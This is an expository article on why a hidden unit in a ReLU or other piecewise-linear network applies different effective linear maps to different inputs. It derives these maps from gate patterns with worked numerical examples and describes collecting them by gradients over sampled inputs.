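# Why a hidden unit's effective linear map varies across inputs, and how sampling many inputs reveals its range of responses

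## Units, gates and regions in a piecewise-linear network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of many small calculations, called units, and those between the input and the output are hidden units. Much research on trained networks starts by asking what a particular hidden unit detects. This question has an exact partial answer for networks built from piecewise-linear parts. For any single input, a hidden unit in effect multiplies each component of the input by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. These weights are the unit's effective map for that input. Beyond the first layer, they can change from one input to the next, so a unit may have a great many effective maps, and a description based on one of them holds for only some inputs.

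Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) set out this contrast between first-layer units and deeper ones in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*. Most of the paper is about how complicated a function a deep network can compute, but the contrast follows from the same elementary mathematics.

### Layers, units and the rectifier

Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, give the standard definition of a unit. It takes the outputs x₁, …, xₙ of all the units in the previous layer (in the first layer, the components of the input itself) and computes the weighted sum

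s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

The numbers w₁, …, wₙ are the unit's input weights and b is its bias. The sum s, which includes the bias, is the unit's pre-activation. The unit then applies an activation function, here the rectifier, or ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, s), which leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training adjusts the weights and biases. The effective map varies across inputs even though these parameters are fixed once training ends.

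The explanation lies in the rectifier's bend at zero. A function is affine if it is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant; with one input its graph is a straight line, with two a flat, possibly tilted plane. (Strictly, a linear function has no constant, but writers on neural networks often say "linear" for both.) A function is piecewise linear if its inputs divide into parts on each of which it is affine. Take

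f(x) = max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1).

For x below 0, both terms are 0, so f(x) = 0. Between 0 and 1, only the first term is nonzero, and f(x) = x. Above 1, both terms are nonzero, and f(x) = x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x. The graph is flat, then rises, then falls, with bends at 0 and 1 and no jumps.

This f is the pre-activation of a second-layer unit that receives max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1) from two first-layer units, with weights 1 and −2. Its value is 0.5 at both x = 0.5 and x = 1.5, but it increases with x at the first point and decreases at the second. Examining the unit only at x = 0.5 would give the correct slope there but the wrong one for every x above 1. Montúfar and colleagues use longer sums of the same kind to fold a line back on itself many times.

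Without rectifiers, a network of any depth would reduce to a single affine function, because a composition of affine functions is itself affine, and its linear map would be the same for every input. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) attributes all of a rectifier network's non-linearity to which units are active. Networks built from convolutions and maxout units are also piecewise linear. A convolution is a linear operation that applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, and a maxout unit outputs the largest of several affine functions.

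### A first-layer unit as a template

A first-layer unit receives the input directly, so its pre-activation is a single affine function everywhere. The pre-activation is zero on a hyperplane, which is a point in one dimension, a line in two, a plane in three, and the equivalent flat surface in more. As Pascanu and colleagues describe it, the rectifier makes the unit output zero on one side of this hyperplane. On the other side, the output is affine, and its gradient (the rate of change with respect to each input component) is the unit's weight vector at every input.

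If the inputs are images, the weight vector has one number per pixel, so it can be drawn as an image, which researchers often call a filter or template. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) reports that first-layer filters often look like pen-stroke detectors when the network is trained on handwritten digits, and like edge detectors when it is trained on patches of natural scenes.

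The picture shows, in a precise sense, what the unit responds to. The weighted sum w·x equals the length of w times the length of x times the cosine of the angle between them. Among inputs of equal length, it is greatest when x points in the same direction as w. As Erhan and colleagues note, the input of bounded length that most activates a first-layer unit is therefore proportional to the unit's weights. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto state the rule more loosely, saying that the neuron is most active when the input looks like its weights. The restriction to equal length matters because doubling every pixel value doubles w·x, so a high-contrast image that resembles the weights only slightly can produce a larger response than a faint image that matches them well. The bias sets how large w·x must be before the unit outputs anything.

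### Gates, gate patterns and regions

It helps to separate whether a unit is on from how strongly it responds. Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, treat each rectifier as a gate that multiplies its pre-activation by 1 if the pre-activation is positive and by 0 otherwise. Conventions differ for a pre-activation of exactly zero, which *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) counts as on, but the output is zero either way.

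An input's gate pattern lists the state of every gate in the network for that input. The input determines the first layer's pre-activations and therefore its gates, and each layer's outputs then determine the gates of the next layer. With the pattern fixed, every unit either passes on an affine function of the input or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to one affine function of the input. Glorot and colleagues therefore describe a rectifier network as an exponential number of linear models that share parameters.

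A region is the set of all inputs with a particular gate pattern. Regions are convex, meaning that the straight line between two inputs in a region never leaves it. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove this for any piecewise-linear activation function in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. For rectifiers, each pre-activation is affine in the input once the earlier gates are fixed, so each gate adds one linear inequality, and any set defined by linear inequalities is convex. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) also relies on this argument. Because regions are convex, if two images share a gate pattern, every blend of the two shares it as well.

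A small network from *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) illustrates these ideas. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden layers of three units each, and no biases. The first-layer pre-activations are x₁, x₂ and −x₂. In the second layer, the first unit weights the three first-layer outputs by −1, 1 and −1, and the other two units copy the second and third first-layer outputs. The network's output is the first of these three units' outputs, minus the second, plus the third.

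| Inputs | First-layer gates | Second-layer gates | Pre-activation of the first second-layer unit | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 1 0 | x₂ | 0 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | x₂ | −x₂ |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 0 1 | x₂ − x₁ | −x₂ |
| x₁ > 0, 0 < x₂ < x₁ | 1 1 0 | 0 1 0 | x₂ − x₁ | −x₂ |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > x₁ | 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | x₂ − x₁ | −x₁ |

Six gates allow 64 patterns, but only seven occur. Five each cover an area of the plane. The other two occur only on the line x₂ = 0, where the second and third first-layer units are both off. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* excludes patterns that cover no area from its count.

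### Regions of a network and pieces of a unit

The table has five regions, but the second-layer unit in its fourth column has only two sets of weights, because max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) always equals x₂. The unit's pre-activation therefore simplifies to x₂ − max(0, x₁). The unit applies the weights (0, 1) to the input when x₁ < 0 and (−1, 1) when x₁ > 0.

A piece of a unit is a connected set of inputs on which the unit keeps the same effective map and the same constant. This unit has two pieces, and each contains several of the network's regions. One reason is that a unit's pre-activation depends only on the gates in earlier layers, so the second-layer gates that separate the last two rows of the table don't affect it. The other is that a change in the earlier gates can leave the map unchanged. For example, crossing x₂ = 0 switches one first-layer unit on and another off, and the two effects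 cancel. A first-layer unit has no gates before it, so it has a single piece, the entire input space.

The distinction is easy to lose in the literature because "linear region" has several meanings. Stargalla and colleagues found six non-equivalent definitions in use. Some depend on the gates, as a region does. Others depend only on the function the network computes. Montúfar and colleagues, for example, define a linear region as a maximal connected set of inputs on which the function is linear. By that definition, the small network has three linear regions, one for each of the outputs 0, −x₂ and −x₁. The region for −x₂ joins three rows of the table and is not convex, because it contains (−2, −0.1) and (2, 1.9) but not their midpoint, (0, 0.9).

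Hanin and Rolnick object that the two notions of region are often conflated, but they show that for typical weights most gate patterns give the network's output a different gradient, so the two counts are close. They note an exception when an entire layer switches off and many regions merge into one linear set. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) explicitly assumes that the two notions agree, and *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) states their agreement as a condition that a network may or may not satisfy. For a single hidden unit, the counts differ for a simpler reason, because the gates in its own layer and all later layers divide the input space without affecting the unit's map. In a deep network, those can be most of the gates.

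### Why a deeper unit has no single template

A deeper unit's boundary between on and off is bent rather than flat. In the small network, the second-layer unit is on where x₂ exceeds max(0, x₁), so its boundary runs along the horizontal axis from the left to the origin, then turns up the diagonal. Hanin and Rolnick call such boundaries bent hyperplanes and show that they can bend only where they meet the boundary of a unit in an earlier layer.

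An example in *Deep ReLU Programming* (2020) makes the difficulty for templates plainer. A second-layer unit there has the pre-activation

max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 1.

Suppose that x₁ and x₂ measure how far two pixels are above or below some average brightness. With both first-layer gates on, the expression becomes 2x₁ − 1 and the unit's weights are (2, 0), so the second pixel is irrelevant. With only the first gate on, the weights are (1, −1), a template for a bright first pixel beside a dark second one. With only the second gate on, they are (1, 1), a template for two bright pixels. With both off, they are (0, 0), and small changes to the input make no difference. Each of these weight vectors is correct for its own share of the inputs. Averaging them would give a fifth vector, (1, 0) if all four counted equally, which the unit does not apply to any input.

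Zeiler and Fergus (2013) observe in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* that feature visualization was mostly limited to the first layer, where features can be projected back to pixels. One earlier technique, which Erhan and colleagues attribute to Lee and co-workers, draws a deeper unit as a weighted sum of the filters in the layer below, keeping only the strongest connections. Erhan and colleagues note that this bypasses the non-linearity between the layers. In the small network above, the sum over all three connections is (−1, 2). The unit's effective weights would equal this sum only if x₂ and −x₂ were both positive, which is impossible.

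Erhan and colleagues preferred to search for the one input of fixed length that most excites a deeper unit, starting from a random image and repeatedly changing it in the direction that increases the response. They tried nine random starts for each unit, and to their surprise most led to roughly the same picture, even in the third layer. This is some evidence that a single picture can describe more of a unit's behaviour than the two-pixel example suggests. But their networks used smooth sigmoid units, which have no on-or-off gates, and finding where a unit's response peaks does not show how the unit behaves across the inputs it ordinarily receives. Zeiler and Fergus object that the method gives no information about a unit's invariances, the changes to an input that leave the unit's response unchanged.

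Montúfar and colleagues kept the gates and accepted that a unit would have many templates. Within any one region, a deeper unit can be read like a first-layer unit, by drawing its effective map as an image. The network's weights and biases determine all the regions, and algorithms exist that list them, but their number can grow exponentially with depth. Montúfar and colleagues instead proposed computing the map at each of a set of inputs, such as the training examples, as they did for a network trained on faces. They concede that this will not find every response a unit is capable of, but they expect a large enough set to find enough of them to understand the unit better. They don't say how large the set must be.

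## How earlier gates fix a unit's linear map, and why the map changes

Once an input has set the gates in the earlier layers, matrix multiplication alone gives a unit's effective map. The same algebra gives the exact change in the map when one of those gates switches, and shows why the unit's response stays continuous at the switch even though the map changes abruptly.

### From gates to one weight vector

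Let Wₗ be the weight matrix of layer l, with one row per unit, and let bₗ and zₗ be the vectors of the layer's biases and pre-activations. Let Dₗ be the diagonal matrix of the layer's gates, as Pascanu and colleagues define it for a network with one hidden layer. The layer's outputs are then Dₗzₗ.

The first layer's pre-activations are affine in the input:

z₁ = W₁x + b₁.

The second layer receives D₁z₁, so its pre-activations are

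z₂ = W₂D₁(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂D₁W₁)x + (W₂D₁b₁ + b₂).

D₁ depends on the input, but it is the same matrix for all inputs that share the first layer's gates. Over those inputs both brackets are constant, so z₂ is affine. Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, prove by induction that this step works at every depth. If layer l − 1 has the pre-activations Ux + c while the gates below it stay the same, then, for as long as its own gates also stay the same, layer l has the pre-activations

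zₗ = (WₗDₗ₋₁U)x + (WₗDₗ₋₁c + bₗ).

For unit j of layer l, only row j of Wₗ matters. Call this row r, and call the unit's own bias b. Unrolling the recursion gives the effective map

u(x) = r Dₗ₋₁ Wₗ₋₁ Dₗ₋₂ ⋯ D₁ W₁

and the effective bias

c(x) = b + r Dₗ₋₁ bₗ₋₁ + r Dₗ₋₁ Wₗ₋₁ Dₗ₋₂ bₗ₋₂ + ⋯ + r Dₗ₋₁ Wₗ₋₁ ⋯ W₂ D₁ b₁.

Montúfar and colleagues give the first formula and note that the bias can be derived similarly; Wei and colleagues write out both. The unit is on only when u(x)·x exceeds −c(x), so a deeper unit's threshold, like its template, can change from one piece to the next. The effective bias c(x) is easy to neglect because it can't be drawn as an image.

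In each product, a zero in D removes one unit's row of weights in the layer below and its column in the layer above. The effective map is the product of the weights remaining after removing every earlier unit that is off. As Sattelberg, Cavalieri and colleagues (2020) point out in *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, the maps of different regions therefore share a structure, since they all come from one set of weights with different rows removed.

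### A worked example

Take two inputs and two first-layer units, with outputs

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1).

A second-layer unit has weights r = (2, −1) and bias 0.5, so its pre-activation is 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5. The first layer's weight matrix W₁ has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), and its bias vector b₁ is (0, −1).

Suppose the first gate is on and the second is off. Then D₁ turns r into (2, 0), and the effective map is 2·(1, −1) + 0·(1, 1) = (2, −2). The effective bias is 0.5 + 2·0 + 0·(−1) = 0.5. The other three patterns work the same way.

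| First-layer gates | Where they occur | Effective map | Effective bias | Test input | h₁, h₂ | Pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 | x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | (1, −3) | 1.5 | (2, 1) | 1, 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 0 | x₁ > x₂, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | (2, −2) | 0.5 | (0, −1) | 1, 0 | 2.5 |
| 0 1 | x₁ < x₂, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | (−1, −1) | 1.5 | (1, 2) | 0, 2 | −1.5 |
| 0 0 | x₁ < x₂, x₁ + x₂ < 1 | (0, 0) | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | 0, 0 | 0.5 |

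The values in the last column come from a forward pass through the network, and the effective maps give the same values. At (2, 1), the map gives 1·2 − 3·1 + 1.5 = 0.5. At (0, −1), it gives 2·0 − 2·(−1) + 0.5 = 2.5. At (1, 2), it gives −1 − 2 + 1.5 = −1.5. At (0, 0.5), the map is just the bias, 0.5.

Different maps can produce the same response, as with the one-input function earlier. The first and last test inputs both give 0.5, but raising x₂ by 0.1 lowers the pre-activation by 0.3 at (2, 1) and doesn't change it at (0, 0.5).

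All four patterns occur here because the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 1 cross. Sattelberg and colleagues give an example with parallel lines. One unit switches on when x₁ + x₂ exceeds −1 and the other when it exceeds 0, so the second can't be on while the first is off. The formula still yields a map for that pattern, but that map applies to no input.

### The same map as a sum over paths

Multiplying out the matrices gives a sum with one term for each path from an input component to the unit, passing through one unit in each layer between. Each term is the product of the weights along the path and the gates of the units it passes through. Since the gates are 0 or 1, a term can be nonzero only if every gate on its path is on. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) defines the activation of a path in this way. Component i of the effective map is therefore the sum of the weight products over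 all paths from input i whose gates are all on.

The effective bias is the same kind of sum, taken over paths that start at a bias. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, treats each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, so the same rule covers weights and biases.

In the worked example, x₂ reaches the second-layer unit by two paths. The path through the first unit contributes −1 × 2 = −2, and the path through the second contributes 1 × (−1) = −1. The total is −3 with both paths open, −2 with only the first open, −1 with only the second open, and 0 with neither open. These totals are the second components of the four maps in the table.

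Real networks have far more paths. In the network that Montúfar and colleagues trained on faces, the first two hidden layers have 1,000 units each, so a million paths join each pixel to each unit in the third layer. If half the units in each of the first two layers are on, 250,000 of those paths are open. Each first-layer unit lies on 1,000 of the million paths, so its gate controls only some of the many small contributions that add up to an effective map.

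### What happens when one gate switches

Let k be a unit in an earlier layer, with effective map uₖ and effective bias cₖ. Of the paths that lead to the unit under study, k's gate affects only those that pass through k. Each of these has a part below k and a part above it. The lower parts of the open paths sum to uₖ for paths that start at an input and to cₖ for paths that start at a bias. The gain g from k to the unit under study is a single number, the sum of the weight products over all open paths between them.

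With the gate of k on, the paths through k contribute g·uₖ to the map and g·cₖ to the bias. With it off, they contribute nothing. So when k switches on and no other relevant gate changes,

u gains g·uₖ and c gains g·cₖ.

When k switches off, u and c lose the same amounts. The gates above k also affect g, but because their pre-activations vary continuously, none of these gates can switch at the crossing unless its own pre-activation is zero at the same input.

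In the worked example, the first unit has map (1, −1), bias 0 and gain 2. Switching it on adds (2, −2) to the later unit's map and leaves the later unit's bias unchanged. The later unit's map changes from (0, 0) to (2, −2) if the second unit is off, and from (−1, −1) to (1, −3) if it is on. The second unit has map (1, 1), bias −1 and gain −1. Switching it on adds (−1, −1) to the later unit's map and raises the later unit's bias from 0.5 to 1.5. If the first unit is already on, the later unit's map changes from (2, −2) to (1, −3).

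The response itself has no jump. At an input x, the two changes together alter the pre-activation by

g·(uₖ·x + cₖ).

The bracket is the pre-activation of k, which is zero exactly where k switches. For instance, x₁ + x₂ equals 1 at (2, −1), so the second unit is about to switch on. The weighted sum of the inputs is 6 and the bias is 0.5 just before it switches, and they are 5 and 1.5 just after, so the total is 6.5 both times.

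Continuity also requires the jump in the weights to be perpendicular to the boundary. Lindsey (2026) proves this for any continuous piecewise-linear function in *The Geometry of Limits in ReLU Network Function Spaces*. Two affine functions that agree all along a flat boundary differ by an affine function that is zero there, and the weights of that difference must be perpendicular to the boundary. Movement along the boundary therefore has the same effect on both sides. In the example, the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 runs in the direction (1, −1), and a step of (1, −1) raises the pre-activation by 4 under both (2, −2) and (1, −3).

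If the inputs are images, switching a single earlier unit on or off changes the map of the unit under study by a scaled copy of the earlier unit's own effective map. The change therefore shows what the earlier unit responds to. The unit under study determines only the scale and sign of the change, through g.

The gain shouldn't be taken to measure the earlier unit's importance, though. Lindsey and Armenta both use the fact that multiplying a rectifier's incoming weights and bias by a positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the network's function unchanged. In the worked example, the first unit could compute max(0, 2x₁ − 2x₂) and pass it on with weight 1. Its gain would fall from 2 to 1, its map would double, and the product g·uₖ would still be (2, −2). Armenta proves more generally that two networks that compute the same function around an input have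 the same map there, however their layers are arranged, provided the input doesn't lie on a boundary of either network.

### Adding up the switches between two inputs

The maps at two distant inputs differ by the sum of the jumps along the way from one to the other. Armenta states this for a network's outputs, but it also holds for a hidden unit, because the unit's pre-activation is the output of the network cut off at that unit. The straight line from (0, 0.5) to (2, 1) in the worked example shows this. The second first-layer unit switches on at (0.4, 0.6) and changes the map from (0, 0) to (−1, −1). The first unit switches on at (2/3, 2/3) and changes the map to (1, −3). The pre-activation starts at 0.5, falls to 1/6 at (2/3, 2/3) and climbs back to 0.5 at (2, 1).

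Armenta's theorem separates these two kinds of change. The pre-activation changes by the average map along the line multiplied by the displacement. Here the average map is (8/15, −32/15) and the displacement is (2, 0.5), so the pre-activation doesn't change. The jumps account for the whole difference between the two maps but add nothing directly to the response. The theorem assumes that the line crosses one boundary at a time, which Armenta does not prove for deep networks.

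Comparing the gates at the two inputs gives only the minimum number of switches between them, because a unit that turns on and then off again looks unchanged. A difference in the effective bias proves that at least one gate has switched, but the first unit in the example can switch without changing the effective bias, because its own bias is zero.

An input that lies exactly on a boundary needs some care. Armenta gives the example

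max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x) + 1,

which equals x everywhere and so has a slope of 1 everywhere. At x = 1, both pre-activations are zero. If zero counts as off, the formula gives a map of 0 and a bias of 1. The value is correct, but the slope is wrong, and it isn't the slope on either side. Inputs of this kind fill no volume, so real-valued data will rarely land on one.

### Switches that change nothing

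If g is zero, a switch in unit k leaves the map and the bias unchanged. Either no open path leads from k to the unit under study, or the contributions of the open paths cancel.

Crossing a first-layer gate's boundary can change a deeper unit's map along one part of the boundary but not along another. Suppose that the second-layer unit of the worked example feeds a third-layer unit with weight 3, and that the third-layer unit has no other inputs. Near (0.6, 0.6), the second-layer unit has a pre-activation of about 0.3 and is on. The gain from the first unit in the first layer to the third-layer unit is then 2 × 3 = 6, and crossing the line x₁ = x₂ changes the third-layer unit's map from (−3, −3) to (3, −9). Near (2, 2), the second-layer unit has a pre-activation of about −2.5 and is off. Crossing the line there still changes the second-layer unit's map, but the third-layer unit's map is (0,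 0) on both sides. Along the line, the second-layer unit switches off at (0.75, 0.75).

The paths cancel only if their weights balance. If k feeds two second-layer units with equal weights, and these feed the unit under study with weights 1 and −1, the gain is zero when both are on but not when only one is.

*Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas* (2026) makes the same distinction between visible switches, which change the slope of the output along a line through the input space, and invisible ones, which don't. The number of affine pieces along the line is one more than the number of visible switches. In a fully connected network, one active unit in each later hidden layer is enough to give the switching unit an open path to the output. Blocked paths therefore occur mainly when layers are narrow, connections are missing or a whole layer is off.

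Two switches can also cancel each other even though each has a nonzero gain. At x₂ = 0 in the earlier six-unit network, one switch adds (0, 1) to the map and the other subtracts it. Lindsey points out that, in a whole network, bends from hidden layers may likewise cancel at the output, so the function can have fewer bends than one would expect from the gates.

### Folding: one later weight vector, several templates

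A unit can use several templates and still respond to them all in the same way. Montúfar and colleagues explain this through identification. A function identifies two sets of inputs if it maps both to the same set of outputs. Later layers then receive the same set of activations from both, so they produce the same set of outputs for both.

Their basic example is the function that takes (x₁, x₂) to (|x₁|, |x₂|). It maps all four quadrants of the plane onto the one where both numbers are positive, like folding a sheet of paper along one axis and then the other. Rectifiers can compute it because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Four first-layer units compute the two terms for each coordinate, and the next layer adds each pair using equal weights.

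Suppose that a later unit weights the folded values by (2, 1) and has the bias −3. Its pre-activation is

2|x₁| + |x₂| − 3.

The unit has one weight vector for the folded values but four for the original input, one for each quadrant: (2, 1), (−2, 1), (−2, −1) and (2, −1). The inputs (1, 2), (−1, 2), (−1, −2) and (1, −2) all give it a pre-activation of 1. If x₁ and x₂ again stand for the relative brightness of two pixels, the four maps look like templates for two bright pixels, for a dark and a bright one, and so on. Together, they show that the unit's response depends on how far each pixel is from the average and not on the direction, but someone who saw only one map would think the direction was essential.

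In general, suppose the folded values equal Ax + a on one region and A′x + a′ on another. A later weight vector v then acts on the input as vA in the first region and vA′ in the second. Pascanu and colleagues compare this to an "or" operation, since the layer reacts similarly to several different inputs. They also argue that it helps explain how networks with so many pieces can generalise, because the pieces share parameters and the network therefore can't choose each piece's slope independently.

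Folds multiply with depth. The function

max(0, x) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + 2·max(0, x − 2)

sends each of the intervals from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3 onto the interval from 0 to 1, with slopes of 1, −1 and 1. If the next layer stretches the result to three times its length and folds it in the same way, nine intervals end up on top of one another. With two inputs, each folded in three, a single layer brings together nine squares, and two layers bring together 81. Montúfar and colleagues note that folds in general need not follow the axes or preserve lengths, so the identified regions can differ in size and orientation.

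A unit's linear map can change without a fold. The outputs of a rectifier layer show which of its units are on, so two inputs with different gates in that layer always give different outputs. Only the next layer's weights can then give them the same output. In the worked example, the region with both gates on fills the quadrant where h₁ and h₂ are positive, the two regions with one gate on map to its edges, and the region with neither on maps to its corner. The unit has four maps, yet no two of these regions share any activations. When a layer outputs max(0, x) and max(0, −x), equal weights in the next layer fold the line by giving x and −x the same value, while weights of 1 and −1 restore x.

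Montúfar and colleagues chose weights that produce as many folds as possible, so their constructions don't show how much trained networks fold the input space. Some later evidence on trained networks comes from Lewandowski, Eghbalzadeh and colleagues (2025), who present what they describe as the first quantitative analysis of folding in *On Space Folds of ReLU Neural Networks*. They track gate patterns along straight lines through the input space and measure the distance between two patterns by the number of gates that differ. By this measure, a straight line in the input generally doesn't stay straight. Lewandowski, Heinzl and colleagues (2025), in *The Space Between*, extend the measure to other activation functions and report that folding increases with depth in networks with low generalisation error and decreases as the error rises. That fits the idea that folds capture symmetries in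 the data. But the measure compares gate patterns, which can change without changing a particular unit's map.

### Other piecewise-linear layers

The derivation requires each layer to be affine once its state is known. Rectifiers meet this condition with two states per unit, and other common components meet it in slightly different ways.

**Leaky rectifiers** multiply negative pre-activations by a small slope, such as 0.1, instead of setting them to zero. Wei and colleagues put the two slopes on the diagonal of D in place of 1 and 0. The jump at a boundary is then g·uₖ times the difference between the slopes, which is 0.9 here. With leaky units in the first layer of the worked example, the region with both units negative has the map (0.1, −0.3) instead of (0, 0), and its bias is 0.6. This map is one-tenth of the map with both units positive, because a negative unit weakens the paths through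 it without removing them. The absolute value is also a two-slope function, with slopes of 1 and −1.

Some piecewise-linear functions also need a constant. The hard tanh function clips its input to between −1 and 1. At a pre-activation of 3, it outputs 1 and has a slope of 0, so the unit's state is the slope 0 and the constant 1. The slope goes into D, and the constant is added to the biases. Dividing the output by the pre-activation, as Armenta's construction does, would give 1/3, which reproduces the output but not the slope. Armenta excludes hard tanh from the results about maps for this reason. Smooth functions such as tanh don't have a constant slope over any range of inputs, so they have no regions and no exact effective map of this kind.

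**Maxout units** output the largest of several affine functions instead of using a gate. For a given input, only the weights of the largest function enter the matrix product. If a unit switches from function a to function b, a later unit's map changes by g·(u_b − u_a), where u_a and u_b are the effective maps of the two functions. The response stays continuous because the two functions are equal at the switch. For example, a later unit that receives max(x₁, x₂, 0) with weight 2 has the map (2, 0), (0, 2) or (0, 0), depending on whether x₁, x₂ or 0 is largest. A rectifier is a maxout unit with two functions, one of which is always zero.

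A convolution is multiplication by a weight matrix with many zeros and repeated entries, and both Montúfar and colleagues and Wei and colleagues treat it that way. Every position uses the same weights but has its own gate. For example, sliding the filter (1, −1) along three pixels produces two units, which respond to x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₃. A later unit that adds their rectified outputs has the map (1, 0, −1) if both are on, (1, −1, 0) if only the first is on, and (0, 1, −1) if only the second is on.

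**Max-pooling** passes on the largest output in a small window. Armenta represents it by a matrix of zeros and ones that selects the largest entry, and the jump in the map has the same form as for maxout. Pooling the two units of the last example, instead of adding them, gives the map (1, −1, 0) or (0, 1, −1), the same edge template in two positions. The inputs (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) both give a pooled value of 1, which is another case of identification. Montúfar and colleagues observe that convolution followed by max-pooling identifies the patches of the input within a pooling window.

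When entries in a max-pooling window tie for the maximum, *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) picks the first one in a fixed order. If every rectifier in the window is off, the entries tie at zero over a whole region of inputs, but the choice doesn't affect the linear map because the gates have already closed all the paths. Max-pooling can also be written with rectifiers, since max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b). Average pooling is linear, so it adds a fixed matrix and no new gate states.

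**Skip connections** carry the output of one layer past the layers that follow and add it further on. The unit's map is then no longer a single product of matrices, but it is still a sum over paths, which now include those through the skip connections. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) uses one graph-based description for networks with skip connections, pooling and batch normalisation. If the input x₁ in the worked example also fed the second-layer unit directly, with weight 0.5, all four maps would gain (0.5, 0) and the differences between them would stay the same. A residual block adds its input to its output, so the input still passes through when every gate inside the block is off.

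**Batch normalisation** rescales a pre-activation z using a mean and a variance. During training these usually come from the current batch of examples, so the response to one input depends on the others and no single map belongs to it. After training, the network normally uses a stored mean μ and variance σ². The layer then computes

γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β,

where γ and β are learned numbers and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is affine in z. Writing s for γ/√(σ² + ε), the layer multiplies the preceding weights by s and changes the preceding bias b to s(b − μ) + β. Armenta warns that counting β alone would give the wrong effective bias, because the stored mean contributes to it too. Freezing the statistics doesn't help with layer normalisation, which calculates its mean and variance from the input it is processing. The scale then varies continuously with the input,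 even where no gate switches.

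## Collecting a unit's maps over a set of inputs

Montúfar and colleagues propose collecting a unit's effective maps over many inputs. This takes only a few lines of code, because neural network training software already performs the necessary matrix multiplication whenever it calculates a gradient.

### The procedure

Take one unit and a sample of N inputs, each with d components. Put the network in the state it has after training, with stored statistics for batch normalisation and with dropout off. (Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. Left on, it would give the maps of a different, thinned-out network each time.) Then, for each input x:

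1. Run x forward through the network, recording the earlier gates and the unit's pre-activation z(x).
2. Calculate the gradient of z with respect to x. This is the effective map u(x).
3. Find the effective bias by subtraction: c(x) = z(x) − u(x)·x.
4. Store u(x) and c(x) as one row of a matrix, and keep z(x) and the gates beside it.

The finished matrix has N rows and d + 1 columns. Sattelberg and colleagues treat rows like these, computed for a network's outputs, as points in a space with one more dimension than the input.

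In the worked example, the unit's pre-activation is 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.5. At (2, 1) this equals 0.5 and its gradient is (1, −3). The weighted sum of the inputs is 2 − 3 = −1, so the effective bias is 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, and the row to store is (1, −3, 1.5).

The gradient equals the effective map because no gate switches close to an input that lies inside a region. Near that input, z is u·x + c with u and c fixed, so its gradient is u. Back-propagation, the standard method of computing gradients, gives the same result through the chain rule, because a rectifier's derivative, like its gate, is 1 when the rectifier is on and 0 when it is off.

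On a boundary, more than one gate pattern fits the input. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) allows the derivative of a rectifier at zero to be either 0 or 1, as long as all the units' gradients follow one pattern that fits. This keeps the calculation consistent but can still give a slope that the function doesn't have anywhere nearby, as in Armenta's example.

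Images with large black areas can put many units on a boundary. A first-layer convolutional unit without a bias has a pre-activation of exactly zero wherever its patch is entirely black. If the software treats the unit as off, the paths through it contribute nothing to the weights on the patch's pixels, even though brightening one of those pixels might switch the unit on.

The subtraction in step 3 can't reveal a mistake in step 2, because it sets c(x) to make the total correct whatever the gradient was. A better test is to move the input slightly and check whether the response changes as the map predicts. From (2, 1) to (2.1, 1), for instance, the pre-activation should rise by 0.1, and it does, from 0.5 to 0.6.

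### Backward or forward

The effective map of a third-layer unit is the product r D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁, and the order of multiplication determines how much computation is needed. A backward pass starts from the left with the single row r, so every step multiplies a row by a matrix. Forward multiplication starts from the right and produces a whole matrix at each step, which holds the maps of every unit in the current layer.

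The face network of Montúfar and colleagues has layers of 1,000, 1,000 and 100 units. If the images have 48 × 48 = 2,304 pixels, the numbers of multiplications for one image are roughly as follows.

| Maps wanted | Backward, one unit at a time | Forward, a layer at a time |
|---|---|---|
| One third-layer unit | 3.3 million | 2.3 billion |
| All 100 third-layer units | 330 million | 2.5 billion |
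| All 1,100 units in layers two and three | 2.6 billion | 2.5 billion |

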